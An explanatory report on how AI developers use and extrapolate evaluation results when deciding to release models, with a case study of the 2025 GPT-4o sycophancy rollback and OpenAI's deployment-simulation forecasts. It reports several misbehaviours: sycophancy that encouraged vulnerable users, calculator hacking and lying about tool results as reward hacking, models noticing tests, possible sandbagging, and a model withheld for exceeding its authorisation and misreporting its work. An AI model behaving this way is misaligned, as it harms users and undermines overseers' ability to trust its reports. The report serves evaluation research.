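# Extrapolated Evaluation Results in Decisions to Deploy AI Systems

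## How test results are used to justify releasing an AI system

Companies that build AI systems test them before putting them into use. In these tests, called evaluations, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks or questions, records its output and scores it against a standard. Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what a model can do at its best, such as finding a security flaw in a program. Others measure behaviour, meaning what it tends to do, such as how often it gives unsafe medical advice. Developers use the results when they decide on deployment, which means making a system available to the public, to selected customers or inside the company that made it.

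No set of tests covers every use. People send a chatbot more requests than any team could write and grade beforehand, including some that nobody foresaw, and a newer model usually replaces it before long. A decision to release therefore always involves extrapolation, which means drawing conclusions about untested cases from tested ones. These conclusions depend on assumptions, many of which are harmless if wrong. A critical assumption is one that, if false, would change the decision.

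*Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, test for dangerous abilities. The cheapest method is to compare a new model with an older one that the company already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standardised question sets), the company infers that it is safe as well. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify the missing skill that they think currently stops would-be attackers, such as laboratory technique, and evaluators test whether the model can supply it. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and evaluators compare their success. Comparisons take days, while simulations cost so much that a developer may not be able to run one for every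 model. The Forum concedes that there is no agreed way to turn the result of even the most realistic simulation into an estimate of real-world risk.

### Who decides, and what they read

A deployment decision determines whether to release, limit, delay or withdraw a system, and on what terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes protocols for deciding whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. Developers commonly separate the people who run the tests from the people who make this decision, so that the testers are not under direct pressure to ship. As a result, whoever accepts the remaining risk probably did not see the tests run and depends on a written account of them.

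At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on release under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both must explicitly approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

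Such reviews sometimes end in a refusal. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its work to users, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass at each move from research to internal use to public release.

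Developers usually spread the written argument over several documents. A company safety policy sets rules in advance, including the levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report is the developer's argument about how much danger its models pose and why. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months and to explaining in it whether the benefits justify the risks.

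These documents draw on an older form, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The application and environment are easier to specify for a reactor, which has one site and one purpose, than for a general-purpose model, whose developer does not know most of the uses for which it is supposed to be safe.

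### Four steps beyond the evidence

Between a table of test scores and a decision to release there can be four separate extrapolations:

1. From a sample of uses to all uses: a developer grades 100,000 conversations, finds no dangerous advice, and concludes that dangerous advice will be rare across a billion.
2. From test conditions to real conditions: a model refuses harmful requests in short scripted exchanges, and the developer expects it to refuse them in conversations that run for weeks.
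3. From a proxy task to a real harm: a model fails a written examination in virology, and the developer concludes that it could not help anyone to make a weapon.
4. From the tested model to later ones: this year's model cannot run a research project unaided, and the developer plans as though next year's will not manage it either.

There is good evidence that test results can fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Results can also depend on the software around a model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from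 Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold (the instructions and tools that turn a bare model into a product) raised one model's score on one measure to the top of the scale but left another model's score unchanged. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is no evidence that it has not noticed one.

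Evidence for each step in an argument may not add up to evidence for the whole argument. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates this with legal research. Suppose one study finds that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and another finds that lawyers at a firm catch most errors in memos drafted by a product built on that model. Both findings may be sound, but the benchmark questions are different from the memos, so the benchmark result doesn't support the finding about memos, which the firm could have reached without it. Using a phrase such as "legal reasoning" for both hides this gap. Such gaps matter in practice. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found such content in more than 17% of queries.

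### What a clean test result allows

The step from a sample to all uses is the one that simple mathematics can handle. Let *p* be the prevalence of some failure, meaning how often it occurs in real use, here per conversation. A developer tests *n* conversations and sees no failure. Each conversation passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual convention is to look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

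(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the developer would have seen at least one failure more than 95 times in 100. The developer therefore argues, with 95% confidence, that 3/*n* is an upper bound on the true rate.

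If a test of 100,000 conversations finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce 30,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion conversations, the developer would need about three billion test conversations with no failures.

Engineers have long used this kind of reasoning to show that mechanical and electrical parts are reliable, and some AI researchers now report it routinely. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models. The system succeeded in all 604 trials, from which the paper derives a failure rate below about 0.5%, consistent with 3/604. The paper limits this claim to cases drawn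 from the same mixture of prompts and models, and disclaims any guarantee for arbitrary inputs. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) warns that an event with a true rate of 1 in 200 still has about a 0.7% chance of never appearing in 1,000 trials.

The formula holds under three conditions, and AI testing strains all of them.

The test conversations must be independent. Suppose the 100,000 conversations are really 1,000 prompts, each run 100 times. If a given prompt always produces the same kind of answer, the developer has only 1,000 independent observations, and the limit rises from 30,000 failures in a billion conversations to three million. Real cases fall between this and full independence.

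Test conversations must also come from the same distribution as real ones, with the same mix of topics, languages, lengths and intentions. A developer can unintentionally break this condition by fixing every failure that the test set reveals and then running the same set again. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) makes the related working assumption that developers have already tuned their systems to pass.

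The limit assumes that the detector, whether a person or another AI model, catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 60,000. If it cannot detect one type of failure, the clean result is no evidence about that type. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the expected number of queries, as above, but under several definitions. Counting gibberish as a failure adds about 61,000 incidents per million queries for GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, and almost none for Google's Gemma. These rates come from 9,000 replies per model to only 90 prompts, so they apply only to queries similar to those prompts.

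Even when all three conditions hold, the bound covers only uses like those in the sample. Judging whether a proxy task represents a real harm, or whether a later model will behave like the one tested, requires other evidence.

### The case for declaring assumptions

Researchers had criticised AI evaluations for years before Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, gave the first full statement of the case for making developers set out what their evaluations take for granted. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. They begin with the reasoning in the companies' own safety policies. For an existing model, evaluators list the ways it could cause harm, design proxy tasks for each and try to get the model to perform them; if they fail, they treat the model as safe. That inference needs three assumptions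 about present capabilities:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
- The proxy tasks are good ones, in the sense that a model which fails the proxy must also fail at the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have done enough elicitation, the work with prompts, tools and extra training that brings out the best a model can do.

For future models, evaluators look for precursors, lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. Here Barnett and Thiergart count seven assumptions, all about forecasts:

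- The evaluators have considered every route to harm open to the next generation of models.
- The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities well.
- A model cannot acquire the dangerous ability without first having the precursor.
- Elicitation has brought out the precursor abilities in full.
- The gap in computing power between precursor and danger is wide enough, and testing frequent enough, to give warning in time.
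- The evaluators are tracking everything that raises capability, including data, architecture and algorithms as well as computing power.
- Their forecasts from all this are accurate.

The two authors think some of these assumptions are easier to justify than others. For misuse by people, a developer might be able to justify the three assumptions about an existing model, because evaluators only need to find what an attacker could find. For a model that acts harmfully on its own, they see no clear way to justify them, since the model might take a route no human had thought of or deliberately underperform in tests. Among the forecasting assumptions, they think tracking the inputs looks feasible if developers have to report honestly. They find no rigorous grounds for claiming that precursors must come first or that the gap is wide enough, and they saw no track record to support the assumption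 that forecasts are accurate.

One proposal is that developers should publish the assumptions they use to extrapolate from evaluation results, with a justification for each, except where publication would help an attacker. Outside experts should review these assumptions. Regulators could then require developers to stop development, and some deployments, if evaluations reveal too high a probability of danger, if the developer has not listed its assumptions, or if the reviewers find its justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

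This proposal is drastic because, by the paper's own verdicts, nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions. A regulator who agreed would have to halt work on any high-risk system whose safety argument needed them. Some readers will accept that conclusion, and others will think it shows the standard is too strict. The paper also leaves open how reviewers would decide what counts as adequate, which would be most of the difficulty in running such a scheme.

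A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argues that even if these doubts are correct, evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but if it fails, the evaluators may not have tried hard enough. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw. Another team then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

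This is strong evidence that a low score can reflect weak testing, but a single benchmark does little to support the paper's broader claim that evaluations of the current kind can never set an upper bound on capability. That claim depends more on the argument that nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. (An upper bound on capability differs from the bound of 3/*n*, which limits how often a behaviour occurs under the conditions sampled.) Doubt about upper bounds directly affects a rule-out, the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

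Companies can partly address the limits of testing by comparing a new model with an older one. They then do not need to know the new model's absolute limit, only that it is no more capable than a model already in use without apparent harm. But the conclusion may be wrong if the older model was misjudged, and the method does not help with a model more capable than all its predecessors. The Frontier Model Forum itself advises caution about negative results, which may come from the design of the experiment. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether tests can miss things than about how developers should respond. Barnett and Thiergart want conservative limits that halt development when a model crosses them, and outside auditors with the same access as the company's own staff. They admit that they have no adequate answer for how to make such systems safe.

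Later work developed the idea of declaration into a form of reporting. *Audit Cards* (2025) cites both papers and proposes that evaluators record their assumptions, justifications and limitations. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that the problem starts earlier, because evaluators need a theory of what it means to be able to do a task before they can treat a score as evidence of that ability. They find that reported performance can change a great deal with the evaluator's modelling assumptions. Reynolds proposes the most detailed scheme, a thirteen-part declaration that evaluators would complete before opening their final test data. It includes the exact claim, the differences between test and use that could invalidate it, who can check each difference, and the events that would require the claim to be reconsidered.

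Anthropic now commits to outside review of a risk report when the report covers sufficiently advanced models and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the company still makes the decision. Anthropic's policy also lists what every risk report must contain, including threats, test results, safeguards and the reasoning about risk, but it does not list assumptions as a separate item.

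### Stated, justified, understood

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system. Now that companies work under time pressure and AI models can draft fluent arguments, a document may be coherent even if nobody understood it, and better paperwork does not solve this problem. For any critical assumption, this leaves the questions of whether the developer stated it, whether anyone justified it, and whether the people who made the decision understood it.

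The developer with 100,000 clean conversations assumes that they resemble real use. That assumption is stated if the system card includes it. It is justified if someone has checked it, for example by comparing the topics, languages and lengths of the test conversations with records of actual ones. It is understood if the executive who approved the release could explain that a test with no failures is compatible with 30,000 failures in real use, and what the company would do if real conversations turned out to be different.

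An assumption can easily be stated, justified, or understood by the people deciding on release without being all three. A system card may include an assumption that nobody has examined, or an engineer may have excellent grounds for one that nobody wrote down. A careful argument may also go to an executive who reads only the summary. An outsider can usually tell from the published documents whether a developer stated an assumption. Judging whether it was justified often requires data that only the company holds, and judging whether the people who decided understood it requires access to them.

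## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and by the next day all users had it. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

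Some of the flattery was comic, as when the chatbot told a user who had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Other replies were alarming. Fortune described a screenshot in which the model warmly encouraged someone who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that another user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received them.

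OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users, who then numbered about 500 million a week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account published on 2 May, describes the review that the update had passed.

### Training and review

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been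 holding sycophancy in check.

Engineers tested many versions of the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. The questions covered mathematics, coding, general usefulness, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI explicitly discourages it in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

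The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. They could miss the chatbot praising a bad idea from a user who meant no harm and never mentioned suicide or illness. OpenAI did measure some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but mainly to track it over time.

OpenAI put the handful of versions with the best scores for intelligence and safety through an A/B test, giving them to a small number of users and comparing those users' reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

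The only unfavourable evidence came from OpenAI's "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off because it prolonged conversations and praised users too much.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but their concern was more with tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, the people who approved the release had a specific behaviour to investigate.

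OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between the favourable test results and the subjective impressions of a few expert testers. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and a week later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers.

### Approval as a measure of benefit

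The release depended on three extrapolations. OpenAI assumed that all users would like what a small group of users liked, that a model that did well on the behaviours OpenAI tracked would also do well on untracked ones, and that replies people approved of at the time would be good for them.

There is little evidence that the small trial gave OpenAI a wrong estimate of average approval. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and neither of the company's accounts reports that ratings fell once everyone had the update. A small trial is much weaker evidence about rare harm. OpenAI later estimated, from a sample of conversations after August 2025, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial of 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Even if the new version had made all seven worse, the average rating would hardly have changed.

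The assumption about untracked behaviours was false for sycophancy, which the tests did not track. High scores in mathematics and coding are almost no guide to whether a model flatters users, so no other test contradicted the trial. However, OpenAI decided to go ahead because of the trial's result.

So the critical assumption, that users' approval meant the model benefited them, did not hold. Later research suggests why. In a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026, 11 AI models took the user's side in personal dilemmas 49% more often than people did. The 2,400 participants still preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Frequent use isn't a reliable sign of benefit either. When OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who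 used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be partly because unhappy people use it more, but in that case a rise in daily use could still be a bad sign.

OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the trial, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well.

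For the same reason, the trial was a poor answer to the testers' warning. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning like theirs has a 20% chance of being right and that a sound update wins 80% of its trials with users. If a flattering update also wins 80% of the time, a win leaves the chance that the testers are right at 20%. If the flattering update wins 90% of the time, because people enjoy flattery, a win raises that chance to about 22%. A result that a flattering model would achieve as easily as a good one gives no reason to dismiss the warning. OpenAI needed a test that a flattering model would tend to fail, such as asking users some weeks later whether the advice had turned out well.

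### Was it reasonable to release the update and watch?

Testers' warnings are often false. People who spend days looking for faults will usually find something, and an update meant to change a model's personality is bound to feel odd to testers who know the old one. A company that held back an update for every such remark would release very little. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the share of earlier warnings that proved false, so an outsider can't say how much weight this one deserved.

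Checking this would have taken little work, though. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's tendency to imitate its user), but had not made either part of its release process. Besides releasing the update or abandoning it because of a feeling, OpenAI could have held it back briefly and written a test.

The better defence of the release is that it was easy to reverse. OpenAI can replace a chatbot's model within a day, whereas a carmaker cannot replace faulty brakes that quickly. When a mistake is easy to undo, a company can reasonably act on weaker evidence, and real use will reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the update, saw that something was wrong and withdrew it. It still holds that real-world use helps it to find subtle problems such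 as changes in tone.

That argument works only if the company can return to a safe version, and it is doubtful that OpenAI did. The restored version, from late March, was itself sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates, which included the March one, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

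Monitoring must also be able to detect the harm. OpenAI noticed public mockery within hours, but people who are grateful for a chatbot's encouragement don't complain about it. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a series of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress in conversations. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to be wary.

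Some harm cannot be undone. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. By October 2026, at least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The Journal also linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Some of these cases involved other models, and the link does not show that the chatbot caused any of them.

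Most of this harm happened outside the few days when the withdrawn update was in use. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, began to discuss suicide with ChatGPT in March and took his own life in April. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that the update made the reinforcement of delusions much worse but did not start it, and he admitted that he did not know how common it was. The defence therefore holds up fairly well for the April update, which OpenAI caught quickly, but much less well for the versions before and after it, which also flattered people and which OpenAI left in place for months.

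### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

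OpenAI introduced the sycophancy tests within about three months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a fixed set of messages chosen to resemble real ones that might draw out flattery, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and GPT-5's fast model, which replaced it, scored 0.052, or 64% lower. OpenAI then sampled replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying ones. The offline test predicted the size of the improvement quite well. But a model can be much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and still be too sycophantic to deploy, and the card's section on sycophancy sets no level that would have stopped the release.

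OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model learned to do well on the kind of measure the company then used to judge it. Mowshowitz warned in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that such training may eventually produce flattery that users don't notice, though he welcomed the immediate improvement. Tests by outside researchers are somewhat reassuring. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to Digital Trends.

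After GPT-5, OpenAI extended its measurements to related harms. In October 2025 it published new tests for emotional reliance with its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced simulated conversations in which an artificial user responds to the model, so that problems can build up over many exchanges. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds forecasts made by replaying past conversations using the new model.

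It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now gives more weight to its testers, because the GPT-5.3 Instant card contains no sycophancy score and no account of what expert testers thought of the model. The card does describe a decision similar to the one in April 2025. On a deliberately difficult set of self-harm conversations, the share of acceptable responses fell from the previous model's 0.936 to 0.884, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during trials with real users, released the model, and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate the disagreement between the test and the trials. This time OpenAI checked the live trial for the harm in question, which is a real improvement on counting approval. But it again gave favourable results from users more weight than a warning from another source, and two months later the GPT-5.5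 Instant card repeated the promise to investigate in the same words.

There is better evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely. But both cases concern models that act on their own, and neither shows that OpenAI would block the release of a chatbot for flattering people.

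The commercial pressure behind the original decision has continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. On 29 October 2026, Tom's Guide reports, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce excessively flattering language. The change mainly affected users on the free and cheapest plans, who had been using GPT-6 Luna for three weeks. Either the tests before release had missed the flattery, or OpenAI had found it and released the model anyway.

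## Predicting misbehaviour rates by replaying real conversations

When OpenAI approved the April 2025 update, it had no estimate of how often the new model would flatter people in ordinary use. Many of its later safety scores don't provide such estimates either. They come from what the company calls Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These scores can show whether a new model handles known problems better, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, because the set leaves out almost everything people normally ask.

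In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which describes a method for predicting the prevalence of misbehaviour directly. They give old conversations to an unreleased model, count how often it misbehaves, and use the count as a forecast. After the release, they compare the forecast with what happened.

### The five steps

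1. Sample: the researchers draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Regenerate: the unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Audit: an automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze and record: the researchers add anything important to their list, fix a grading procedure for each item, and record the share of replies that show it as the predicted rate.
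5. Check: if the company releases the model, the researchers run the same grading procedure on real conversations and compare the two rates.

Random sampling matters most here. The sample contains common and unusual requests in roughly their real proportions, so nobody has to guess beforehand which situations will cause trouble. The developer still needs enough conversations, and an audit and graders good enough to detect what goes wrong in them.

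The simulation covers a single reply, so the new model never receives a user's reaction to what it wrote. The team simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

For the test, the team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations came from four "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence on the chatbot, and most of the other nine were forms of deception. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

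### Forecasts against outcomes

The team produced 60 forecasts, one for each behaviour in each of the three later models. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where an error by a factor of two counts equally whether the behaviour is rare or common. This scale suits rates that range from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

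The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from telling common behaviours from rare ones. A forecast that repeated the previous model's rates would probably correlate well too. Predicting how rates change between models is harder. In the nine content categories that Challenging Prompts cover, there were 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test gave no direction.

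Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model for which the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The simulation was right about all four, but the other nine cases are retrospective.

A decision-maker also doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful to know how often predicted changes came true. Based on the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation predicted that a rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of 27 comparisons, and it got the direction right in ten of those. Both mistakes concerned GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that the model's help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter.

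### The previous model's rate as a rival forecast

The simplest forecast is that misbehaviour rates will not change. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the test did not support it (p = 0.66). Their simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

The scoring rule affects how to read this. It penalises a forecast according to how improbable the forecast made the observed count. For rare behaviours, the penalty beyond what a perfect forecast would incur is very nearly

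*q* ln(*q*/*p*) − (*q* − *p*)

where *p* is the predicted rate and *q* the actual one. The penalty is zero when they are equal. It grows with the size of the miss, but also with how common the behaviour is. The worst miss of all, by a factor of 21, concerned a fairly rare behaviour and cost about 73 in units of one per 100,000 replies. A miss by a factor of only 2.5 on a common behaviour cost about 105.

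As a result, three categories largely determined the result of the comparison. The simulation did far better than the previous rate on lying about tools (misreporting what a search or other tool returned), but far worse on fabricated facts and "calculator hacking". The differences in the other 17 categories almost cancelled out. Because the result depends on so few categories, it is weak evidence that the simulation is no better than assuming no change, but it doesn't show that the simulation is better.

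The paper also reports that the simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because the team could identify those categories only after seeing the outcomes, and the previous rate is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in every one of them. Among the nine categories whose rates changed less, the simulation was more accurate in three.

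The table gives some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

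### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. A user who sees the search may think the answer has a source, when the model only calculated it. This behaviour is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the training was meant to encourage. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1.

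With GPT-5.4, the rate of calculator hacking rose from 11.0 to 35.2 per 100,000 replies, although the simulation had predicted a fall to 1.7. Over a billion replies, that is 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000. The harm in each case is probably small, but an executive who read this forecast would have thought the problem was solved. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

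The simulation predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the real rate rose two and a half times, an error that is more worrying after the events of 2025. In all, five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Low forecasts are worse for a release decision because they can let a problem through, while high ones cause some delay.

The search for unknown misbehaviour went better. When the team audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that it knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these models. OpenAI could therefore have known about the behaviour before release.

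The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 conversations or more, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The claim therefore depends on the audit catching any behaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is that the audit caught one fairly common behaviour.

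### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the researchers took their sample. To separate these, the team ran GPT-5.4 again on GPT-5.4's own conversations once they were available. In a perfect test environment this rerun would reproduce the real rates, apart from chance. Any gap between the rerun and the real rates therefore measures the fault in the environment. The gap between the rerun and the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, measures the effect of the change in conversations. The two multiply:

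forecast/actual = (forecast/rerun) × (rerun/actual)

These errors can also cancel out. If the old conversations doubled the predicted rate and a faulty environment halved it, the forecast would look accurate despite both errors.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Without that fault, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it used different software from what served real users, which it has since corrected. Web searches and other tools are a more lasting problem, because their results depend on things outside the conversation that may have changed.

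This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can foresee what users will do. But the figure of 2.5 comes from one pair of closely related models released three months apart, so it gives little idea of what would happen after a major change to the product.

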